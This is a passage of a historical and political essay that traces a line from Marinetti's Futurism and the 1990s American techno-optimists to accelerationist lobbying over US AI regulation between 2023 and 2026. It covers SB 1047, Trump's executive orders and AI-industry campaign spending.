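The danger to Futurism grew as Italy moved closer to Germany. Hitler had denounced Futurists by name in 1934, and in 1937 the Nazis mocked modern artists in the *Degenerate Art* exhibition. In 1938, as Italy passed its own laws against Jews, the journalist Telesio Interlandi and the party boss Roberto Farinacci campaigned for a similar attack on modern art, which Interlandi's newspaper called foreign, Bolshevik and Jewish. Marinetti fought back in the press and at a public meeting in a Rome theatre in December. The authorities soon closed *Artecrazia*, the Futurist journal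 that had supported him most loudly.

Italy never banned modern art. Marinetti's protest may have helped, but so did Giuseppe Bottai, the powerful education minister, who wanted to keep modern artists on the regime's side. Mussolini also had little interest in copying Hitler's taste. Marinetti defended modern art as Italian and Fascist, and he did not break with the regime over its laws against Jews. As a Fascist in good standing, he could save some paintings, but he had no influence over the alliance with Germany that threatened them. In 1942, at sixty-five, he volunteered for the Russian front.

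### Germany's reactionary modernists

The historian Jeffrey Herf described a German counterpart in *Reactionary Modernism* (1984). Many German nationalists of the 1920s hated the Enlightenment, parliament and commerce. Herf shows how writers such as Ernst Jünger and Oswald Spengler, along with professors of engineering, reconciled this hatred with support for modern technology. They treated technology as an expression of the German will and soul, which made it part of national culture rather than of "civilisation", their word for the world of money and reason. Some of them, and later the Nazis, blamed the evils they saw in industry on Jewish finance, which let them accept industrial technology itself. Herf's account fits Mussolini, who celebrated both seaplanes and Roman ruins, better than it fits Marinetti, who wanted machines in order to get rid of the past. Herf also found these ideas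 in engineers' journals, whereas Futurism had few followers among engineers.

### The comparison with "technofascism"

Critics of today's technology companies have revived the comparison. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) asks whether a new pattern of capitalist power is forming around the largest technology firms. He points to Elon Musk's promotion of far-right parties in Europe, Peter Thiel's warnings about the Antichrist, and Andreessen's "enthusiasm for the futurist fascism of Marinetti". His main example is Palantir, which builds data systems for armies, police and immigration officials. He quotes the critic Jathan Sadowski, who says Palantir's purpose has always been "to provide the data infrastructure for fascism".

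Noys makes a more cautious comparison with Futurism itself. He thinks Futurism's fate is a warning to accelerationists, because a movement that offers people only the prospect of merging with technology stops asking who controls the technology.

The weakest part of Toscano's case is the link to Marinetti. The material Andreessen borrowed dates from 1909, ten years before Fascism existed, and he left out the praise of war. Toscano's argument about Palantir does not depend on this link, and he himself warns against giving too much weight to what the technology right says. Many of the legal and technical instruments that worry him were built under both liberal and conservative governments, and he thinks the change lies in how they are arranged.

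The political settings differ too. Fascism came to power with armed squads, and by the end of 1926 it had banned every other party. Toscano reports that the Democrats swept the American midterm elections of 2026, and that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, then began to present himself as centre-left. American companies can still lose from an election and adjust to the result, unlike companies in Mussolini's Italy. The Italian regime also nationalised banks and closed the country to imports, while Andreessen wants free markets.

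Above all, the Futurists were artists who controlled no industry. Marinetti had a fortune, but he spent it on books, theatres and travel, and he owned no factory, patent or newspaper that the state needed. Mussolini could therefore give him a uniform and ignore his programme. Today's technology executives own the computers, software and satellites that governments use, so officials have to bargain with them. Some scholars use "technofascism" for a case in which technologists did have power. The historian Janis Mimura applies it to the Japanese officials and engineers who planned heavy industry in occupied Manchuria in the 1930s and then brought their methods home to run the war economy.

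In Italy, too, the closer match for a technology executive is an industrialist. Agnelli helped pay for Mussolini's newspaper in 1914, became a senator in 1923 and sold the regime aircraft, trucks and engines for twenty years, all without any philosophy of speed. If a few large firms and an authoritarian government are now coming to depend on each other, the evidence will be in the firms' contracts and donations, and a quotation from Marinetti adds very little to it.

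## Techno-optimists and American internet policy in the 1990s

In the 1990s, a group of American writers and investors who wanted faster technological change had allies in both government and industry, whereas Marinetti had been allied with a head of government but had no industry behind him. Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House of Representatives from January 1995, had admired one member of the group for twenty years, and telephone and cable companies wanted many of the same laws as the group. This movement is the closest precedent for the AI accelerationists of the 2020s.

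### A Magna Carta for cyberspace

In August 1994 four technology enthusiasts published a manifesto subtitled "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". They were Esther Dyson, who edited a computer industry newsletter; George Gilder, who had written a best-selling defence of Ronald Reagan's economics; George Keyworth, who had been Reagan's science adviser; and Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock* and *The Third Wave*. They labelled the text Release 1.2, as if it were software. Moore (1995), who circulated a condensed copy with his own commentary, dates that release to 22 August.

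*Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) borrows Toffler's division of history into three waves, based on farming, factories and knowledge. Factories made identical goods for a mass market, and government followed their model by becoming large, standardised and centralised. But people can copy information at almost no cost, and computers make it cheap to give each customer something different. Dyson, Gilder and colleagues conclude that the new economy is too complex for any bureaucracy to manage, and that government should shrink, perhaps by half or more.

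"Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age" (1994) says that the Third Wave will arrive whatever anyone does, but also that leaders of democracies have a duty to "facilitate, hasten, and explain the transition". Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" combined inevitability and urgency in the same way in 2023.

The techno-optimists' best argument concerns competition. In static competition, many firms sell similar products and push the price down, which might produce faster and stronger horses. In dynamic competition, a new technology, such as the automobile, replaces the old one. In 1980 IBM had more than half of the world computer market, but start-ups selling personal computers ended its dominance within a decade, while the government hardly noticed.

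The further claim that cheap knowledge destroys economies of scale is wrong. A program that costs $10 million to write costs $10,000 a copy if 1,000 people buy it and $1 a copy if 10 million do, so the biggest seller has an enormous advantage. After start-ups beat IBM, Microsoft became dominant, and later Google and Facebook did too.

Dyson and colleagues saw a role for government. They wanted it to define property rights in cyberspace, replace price controls with antitrust law and rewrite the tax rules, and they expected this to take more government activity than at any time since the New Deal. They also complained that federal price limits had confiscated "$___ billion" from cable operators, and published the sentence with the number left blank.

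### The foundation and the Speaker

The Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, published Dyson and colleagues' *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (1994). A version printed that autumn in New Perspectives Quarterly credits the foundation as sponsor. Its founder and president, Jeffrey Eisenach, had been executive director of GOPAC from 1991 to 1993, a committee that Gingrich chaired and that worked for a Republican majority in the House.

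The House Select Committee on Ethics' *In the Matter of Representative Newt Gingrich* (1997) shows how closely Gingrich worked with the Progress and Freedom Foundation. He taught a college course, "Renewing American Civilization", which went out to groups around the country by satellite, cable and videotape. The foundation took over managing the course in late 1993, then raised and spent all the money for it in 1994 and 1995. Over three years the course cost about $1.2 million, paid for mostly with tax-deductible gifts. Gingrich had told the committee that the course had no political purpose, and he later admitted this was untrue. The House reprimanded him and ordered him to pay $300,000. In 1999 the tax authorities cleared the foundation.

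The foundation's donors included AT&T and the regional telephone company BellSouth. American law lets such foundations keep their donors' names private, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company gave in 1994. The companies had an obvious interest in the manifesto's first proposal, to let telephone and cable firms build a network together. Dyson and colleagues called a forced contest between the two industries "contrived" and even elitist, because duplicate networks would delay access for poorer people. This position was at odds with their admiration for competition, since a merged network would have had no rival in most homes.

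The donors didn't necessarily dictate the text. Toffler had begun developing his theory long before the foundation existed, and Gingrich, then a young history lecturer, had sought him out in the early 1970s. In 1994 Gingrich wrote a foreword to a short book by Toffler and his wife Heidi, *Creating a New Civilization*, and recommended it to new Republican members of Congress. The Magna Carta therefore gave a programme to a politician who already held its view of history.

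Budget concerns sometimes tempered Newt Gingrich's enthusiasm for technology. In January 1995 he suggested a tax credit to help the poor buy laptops, but he soon withdrew it, calling it a dumb idea.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to warn it about the likely effects of new technologies. Committees asked for studies, and the office set out the options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications by the office. In its last full year, the office had a budget of $21.3 million and a limit of 143 permanent staff, and it also used many contractors. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, in the first budget after the Republicans won both houses.

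The Republicans said they were saving money and removing duplication. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought that the Congressional Research Service could do much of the office's work. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, made the same argument but conceded that the office "has done a good job". Robert Walker, a close ally of Gingrich who chaired the House science committee, later complained that the office's reports often arrived after Congress had decided.

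Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent. But the Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own budget before asking others to accept cuts, and they also cut the funding of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, by about a quarter over two years. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed keeping the technology office's work going at lower cost by cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the rest to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. The House agreed, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the final law funded only the technology office's closure.

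Many conservatives had also distrusted the office for years. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy. In 1984 the office published a paper that cast doubt on Reagan's planned missile shield, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of political bias.

These motives are enough to explain the closure. Dyson and colleagues don't mention the office, and their theory gave no clear reason to abolish it. Toffler himself had proposed a "technology ombudsman" in *Future Shock*, a public agency to investigate complaints about harmful uses of technology. The movement may have contributed indifference at most, since a Speaker so interested in the future could probably have saved the office but chose not to.

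Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so reviving it would only take money. Congress instead asked its auditors to try the work, and they began with a $500,000 pilot and published a study of biometrics at the border in 2002. Members proposed restoring the office's funding in 2003 and 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress*, but without success. The auditors had produced only 16 technology assessments by 2019, when they set up a dedicated team of 49 analysts. That year the House voted $6 million to reopen the office, less than a fifth of its final budget after inflation, but the final law left the money out.

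Supporters are still trying to revive the office. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which supports the revival, cites a bipartisan Senate bill. In May 2025, according to the center's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, 34 representatives again asked for $6 million and gave artificial intelligence as one of their reasons.

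The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has taken a different route and drafted two bills. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give the auditors' team a permanent legal basis. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser for Congress.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

When the government broke up AT&T in 1984, it left seven regional companies, the Bells, with monopolies on local calls but barred them from selling long-distance ones. Other rules kept telephone companies out of cable television. Each industry wanted to enter the others' markets and protect its own, and by the early 1990s most politicians agreed that the barriers between these markets should be removed.

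The Democratic-controlled House passed two bills to do so in June 1994, eight weeks before the Magna Carta appeared, by 423 votes to 5 and 423 to 4. The bills died in the Senate that September after the Bells and leading Republicans objected to the terms. In February 1996 a Republican Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, and Bill Clinton signed it. The Magna Carta therefore cannot have been the source of the plan, though it could have shaped the details.

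| What Dyson and colleagues wanted | What Washington did | Who else had a stake |
|---|---|---|
| One network built by telephone and cable companies together | Let each industry enter the other's business, but generally stopped companies from buying each other in the same area | Telephone and cable companies, consumer groups |
| Antitrust law in place of price and entry rules | Ended most cable price controls from 1999, but made the Bells lease their lines to rivals on regulated terms | Cable and long-distance companies |
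| Private ownership of the radio spectrum | Kept licensing it, and gave television stations extra channels free | Broadcasters |
| Less reliance on copyright | Strengthened copyright in 1998 | Film and music companies |
| Faster tax write-offs for computers | Kept the five-year schedule through the 1990s | Computer makers |
| No "Clipper chip" through which officials could decode private messages | Gave up the chip, but restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000 | Software companies, civil liberties groups, security agencies |

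The movement got little that a powerful industry didn't also want, and it lost to the broadcasters and film companies when they opposed it. In 1995 the foundation proposed abolishing the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting. Congress instead gave the commission dozens of new rules to write, and the commission's first major order on local competition ran to about 700 pages.

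Gingrich sometimes got ideas from people with a financial interest in them. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Accuse Gingrich of Conflict Over Adviser* (1995) reported that Donald Jones, a Republican donor, had advised Gingrich on telecommunications as an unpaid volunteer from December 1994 to July 1995, while Congress was rewriting the law. Jones owned cable systems and a business that sold internet access. He may well have believed the Magna Carta's arguments, but deregulating the cable industry would also have made him richer.

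After the Act, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which the Commerce Department repeated in a 1998 report. At that rate, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold in three years. It was roughly doubling each year, which would be eightfold growth over the same period. Gilder, who by then sold a newsletter on technology shares, promoted the fibre company Global Crossing and lost much of his own money when it went bankrupt in January 2002. The telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt that July, and the industry's shares lost about $2 trillion in value.

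The Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged the telecom boom by inviting new companies into the market, but it can't be the whole cause, because European telephone companies also badly damaged their finances in those years by overpaying for mobile licences. The boom's surplus fibre made moving data very cheap, which benefited the next generation of internet companies.

### Section 230 and a declaration of independence

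The movement more plausibly influenced one part of the 1996 law. In 1991 a federal court had ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a libel on one of its forums, because it didn't review what people posted there. In 1995 a New York court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a libel, partly because it removed offensive messages. A company that moderated its forums therefore faced more legal risk than one that did nothing.

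Two congressmen, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230. Under it, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, and it may remove material in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. The House added it to the telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4. The Senate preferred a measure by the Democrat James Exon to punish people who sent indecent material to minors. Gingrich publicly opposed Exon's measure as a violation of free speech, against the wishes of many religious conservatives in his own party. Congress passed both measures.

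On Section 230, the techno-optimists had an ally who used some political influence to support a principle. Telephone and cable companies had less at stake in the clause than in the rest of the bill, and the law's preamble credits the internet's success to "a minimum of government regulation", a phrase that would fit in the Magna Carta. But Dyson and her colleagues hadn't discussed liability. Online services and civil liberties groups lobbied for the clause, which was a response to the Prodigy ruling. The techno-optimists probably made Section 230 easier to pass, though they didn't come up with the idea.

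John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, hated the indecency clauses of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. On 8 February, the day Clinton signed the Act, Barlow wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He called governments "weary giants of flesh and steel" and argued that they had no sovereignty online, because users had never consented to their rule and because government laws dealt with matter, which did not exist in cyberspace.

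Barlow went much further in rejecting government authority than Dyson and colleagues, who had quoted him approvingly on copyright but wanted governments to define and protect property. His claim that there is no matter in cyberspace was wrong, since police can seize a server and arrest its owner. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency clauses of the Communications Decency Act, so a branch of government protected the freedom that Barlow thought governments couldn't restrict.

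Section 230 survived, and in 1997 a federal appeals court read it broadly, holding that AOL was not liable for defamatory posts even after it had been told about them. Congress narrowed the protection in 2018 to allow some sex-trafficking claims, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether it covers recommendation algorithms. Some of the world's largest companies came to rely on the law, which Cox and Wyden had written for forum operators.

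### Clinton's rules for electronic commerce

In July 1997 Clinton and his vice-president, Al Gore, published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The framework also called on governments to avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary rules simple and predictable, and put no tariffs on goods delivered online. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to impose such tariffs for the time being, and Congress passed a temporary ban on new taxes on internet access.

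The administration's framework resembles the Magna Carta, but it had its own sources. Gore's September 1993 plan for a national information network put private investment first eleven months before the Magna Carta appeared. Ira Magaziner, who led the work on the framework, had previously designed Clinton's failed plan for government-led health insurance, so he was hardly a libertarian by temperament. He consulted widely with companies that wanted one light set of rules worldwide. Gore and Gingrich both admired Toffler and had belonged to the same congressional group on the future in the 1980s.

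Dyson served on Clinton's advisory council on the information network, and in 1998 she became the first chair of ICANN, the body the administration set up to manage internet domain names. Giving that job to a private non-profit organisation instead of a government agency or the United Nations was close to what the movement wanted. But Magaziner and the engineers who already ran the system had their own reasons for the choice, and Dyson became chair after the main decision.

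### The Californian Ideology

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, of the University of Westminster in London, published the best-known attack on the movement, "The Californian Ideology", in 1995. They argued that San Francisco's hippies and Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs had merged their beliefs. Both groups distrusted the state and thought computers would free the individual, so former radicals at *Wired* could agree with Gingrich. Pérez-Urbina sees this mixture as an early form of the faith in technology that he studies in AI executives.

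Barbrook and Cameron objected mainly that believers in free markets had forgotten that American taxpayers paid for the internet's forerunners, mostly through the defence budget. The criticism applies to Dyson and colleagues, who wrote that no political coalition had ever subsidised personal computing. In the early 1960s the air force's missile programme and NASA bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, and those orders helped lower the price enough to make personal computers possible. Dyson and colleagues also claimed that access to personal computing was already effectively universal, when only about a quarter of American households had a computer.

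Barbrook and Cameron's second objection was about who would benefit. They compared the Californians to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while slaves worked his land, and predicted that a prosperous class of digital workers would live apart from the poor. They wanted Europe to develop the new media through a mix of public money, private firms and amateurs, and pointed to France's Minitel, a state-sponsored network of home terminals.

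Louis Rossetto, co-founder of *Wired*, sent a furious reply blaming Europe's lag on its high taxes, its rigid labour laws and its state telephone monopolies, which kept prices high and service bad. Finland had much higher taxes than the United States, but in the mid-1990s it had more internet hosts per person. It also had dozens of competing telephone companies. So Rossetto was probably wrong about taxes and right about monopolies. The history of Minitel, the French state's network, also supports his view of monopolies. It worked well for years but couldn't keep up with the open internet, and the operator shut it down in 2012.

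The dispute also interested academics. *Introduction to the Forum on A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Poster, 1996) opened a discussion of the Magna Carta in the journal *The Information Society*. Neither side fully explains how the internet grew. Public money paid for the risky early research, when no company could see a profit, and private companies spread the results much faster than a government agency would have.

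Marc Andreessen's career benefited from both public funding and private enterprise. As a student he helped write Mosaic, the first widely popular web browser, at a University of Illinois laboratory that received money under a 1991 law sponsored by Gore. He later said that private industry would not have produced it, or would have taken years longer. He then went to California, co-founded Netscape and became rich at twenty-four. In 2023 he did not include Gore among the patron saints of techno-optimism, a list that named Gilder, Rossetto, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and Stewart Brand, who had published the hippies' *Whole Earth Catalog*.

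## Accelerationists and American AI policy since 2023

On 30 October 2023, two weeks after Marc Andreessen posted his manifesto, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that was the federal government's first big step to regulate AI. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. In December Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support politicians of either party who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to choke it off.

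The techno-optimists of the 1990s had depended on a friendly Speaker of the House and on telephone companies that wanted the same laws. The accelerationists of the 2020s had more money of their own, and some joined the government, where they could help draft executive orders. They also tried to win over the public. They did better on decisions that needed only the president's signature than on those that needed other people's votes.

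### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model contributed to many deaths or caused at least $500 million in damage.

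Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's SB 1047 throughout the summer of 2024. Some investors told start-up founders that they could go to prison under the bill, but its criminal penalty was for lying to the state under oath, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed that penalty in August. Hardly any start-up would have reached the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs. The firm had a better objection about open models, which anyone can download and change. Their developers can't foresee what strangers will do with them, but under the bill they might still have been held responsible for some of the results.

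Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz. After the bill was amended, Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size, although a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be just as dangerous. That is not an accelerationist argument, because it supports wider regulation. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he presumably did not want to lose them.

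Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The opponents of SB 1047 won a year's delay and a weaker law. It is unclear how much Andreessen Horowitz contributed, since Google, OpenAI and Pelosi might have persuaded Newsom without its help.

### Trump and the repeal of Biden's order

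On 16 July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz said on their podcast that they would back Donald Trump. They criticized Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and AI and his proposal to tax gains on unsold assets, which would have cost them a great deal. Each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump. Musk, who backed SB 1047 that August, spent more than $250 million on the election.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, in a list of 78 orders and memoranda. This ended what the law firm Linklaters describes as testing and reporting requirements for AI developers. Accelerationists had wanted the repeal and welcomed it, but there is little reason to think they caused it. Trump had promised to cancel the order in December 2023, seven months before the endorsement, and the Republican platform had repeated the promise. He made the promise at a rally in Iowa, where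 he was worried about censorship and said he would ban the use of AI to suppress Americans' speech.

Trump's appointments made more difference. In December 2024 he chose the investor David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast *All-In*, to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency. He also made Sriram Krishnan, who had recently been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a senior adviser on AI. According to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Sacks built that agenda on speed, deregulation and the Chinese threat. Sacks left the White House after a year but stayed on as co-chair of the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen.

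### The Action Plan

Accelerationists had allies in the Trump administration and helped draft and launch its AI plan. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to write the plan within 180 days. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had argued against SB 1047, joined the White House science office in April and did much of the drafting. Trump launched America's AI Action Plan on 23 July at an event that *All-In* co-hosted.

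| What accelerationists wanted | What the administration did in 2025 | Who else had a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer federal rules on AI | Told agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back | Most AI companies wanted the same |
| Freedom to publish open models | Encouraged them | Meta, university researchers, and officials alarmed by the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| More electricity | Promised faster permits for data centres and power lines | Data-centre builders and utilities |
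| No separate state rules | Advised agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome laws | OpenAI and Google had asked for a single federal approach in March |
| More visas for foreign engineers (Krishnan and Musk, though not everyone) | Left them out of the plan, and in September put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas | Employers opposed the fee, and populists wanted fewer visas |
| Little government oversight of models | Kept a federal centre that tests them for dangers to national security | Security officials |

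As in the 1990s, the accelerationists got their way only where large companies or worried officials wanted the same thing. They lost on visas when another part of Trump's coalition objected. The White House plan also called for research on how AI models work and how to control them, and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Andreessen had listed "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names used by a campaign against technology, so his influence on the drafting had limits.

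Officials' language doesn't settle whether accelerationists have influenced American AI policy, because politicians of all kinds promise to build things. JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and a former employee of Peter Thiel, called the future "something to be built, not awaited" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The phrase would suit Andreessen's essay "It's Time to Build".

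### The attempt to stop the states

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most of the AI rules that companies faced came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

The clause can be traced to Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who in 2024 proposed a moratorium on new AI rules as a "learning period". Fifteen years earlier he had been president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, the think tank behind the 1994 Magna Carta for cyberspace. His career in Washington is therefore one link between the 1990s movement and AI policy that does not involve Nick Land or e/acc.

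Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and other large technology companies wanted the moratorium on state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against it on his show. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared for her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, then withdrew from the deal. In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition, but the movement's money and appointments had clearly failed to produce a majority.

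Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order in which he set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one's effect depends on the courts and Congress.

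There is some evidence that accelerationists influenced the drafting of the order. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would write rules to suit it. A draft of the order that leaked in November reportedly made much the same accusation, without naming the company, and blamed those it accused for the growth of state laws. Companies might have asked for preemption without that theory, so its presence in the draft points to the movement's influence. The signed version leaves it out, which suggests that somebody in the White House thought it unwise.

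Trump justified the order by citing the race with China. Three days earlier he had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers there, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was much better than the chips Nvidia had been allowed to sell there before, and Chinese developers were short of computing power. Sacks argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. This is possible, but allowing them was a considerable risk for a government whose main concern was to stay ahead, and Nvidia's interest in the sales is a simpler explanation for the decision.

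The administration also pressured individual legislators. In early 2026 the White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he refused, attacked the AI industry's political money, and won his race for the state Senate.

### The defenders' case

These policies may have been right regardless of who first asked for them. The argument for a single national law is strong. A developer releases a model to the whole country at once, so a strict California law in practice also applies to Texans, who can't vote in California elections. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a company with ten employees can't study them all. Defenders of the repeal can point out that Biden based his reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a law from the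 Korean War, and that Congress never voted for those rules.

White House spokesman Kush Desai made a broader claim to Basu, that Trump's openness to technology leaders is a major reason America's lead has widened. This is hard to test because the United States already led when Trump took office, and it owed much of that lead to capital, chips and the export controls Biden introduced in 2022.

In 2025 the administration tried to remove state AI rules before Congress had agreed on anything to replace them, and opponents focused on this gap. The nonprofit Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026, objects to freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", as KERA News (2026) reports. People who prefer one federal law to fifty state ones can share this objection, since their argument depends on there being a federal law.

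### Leading the Future

In August 2025 the accelerationists gained a political fund, Leading the Future, which supports light regulation and one national rulebook for AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that its backers aimed to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. By the end of March 2026 the fund had raised $75.5 million, 99 per cent of it from three households. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $25 million jointly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

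Leading the Future (2026) reported exactly $25 million in receipts for the first quarter of 2026 in its official filing. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists two gifts that make up the whole sum, from Andreessen and Horowitz, both dated 11 February. The network itself has claimed larger totals, with $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, according to NOTUS (2026), and more than $140 million in all by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But these totals include affiliated groups, among them a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

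Andreessen paid directly for a campaign to put his manifesto into effect, which Marinetti tried only once, winning a few thousand votes. The funding still doesn't show whether Andreessen and Brockman acted from belief or self-interest. Andreessen's firm owns shares in many AI companies and Brockman helps run one, so both would profit from lighter rules even if neither cared about the future of civilisation.

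Company money also funded the groups that wanted stricter rules. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action had reached $40 million by November, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred their use on elections. Other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to super PACs, which can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage puts spending by the groups that wanted stricter rules at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the accelerationist side. Citation Needed gives a higher accelerationist figure, counting $37.6 million for Leading the Future alone.

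The AI super PACs spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't celebrate, which one of its critics, quoted by Axios, took as an admission that it hadn't been responsible for the result. The fund had shown that candidates who supported regulation could face heavy spending against them, but it hadn't gotten a winner who opposed regulation.

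After that it became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of their other general-election money went to candidates who were going to win anyway, which makes a fund look powerful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

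Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races in November 2026 and lost all of them. It spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In the same elections, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, won Pelosi's old seat in Congress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

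As Gage warns, it was a wave year. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so many of the fund's Republican candidates would probably have lost even without any argument about AI. Most of Public First's Republicans lost too. The local votes are better evidence of public opinion because ballot measures have no party labels. Voters were probably thinking more about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs than about the speed of AI research, but the votes still matter to the movement because it needs data centres.

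The accelerationists seem to have known that their case wouldn't win votes. Before the Texas primary in March, one of the fund's affiliates spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it praised him as a "MAGA warrior" who would help to "defeat China" through investment in technology, and never mentioned AI. Gober won, but an advertisement that leaves out AI doesn't persuade the public to support the accelerationists' position on it.

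### Thirty days of government access

The movement's allies in the White House were meanwhile becoming less reliable. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Officials saw that it could help attackers break into banks and power grids, and in May the administration considered inspecting the most powerful models before their release. The law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* mentions months of reported debate between officials worried about national security and officials who wanted to avoid regulation.

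Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) summarises it as a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing models widely, together with better cyber defences and more prosecutions of AI-enabled attacks. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the draft that Trump rejected in May would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

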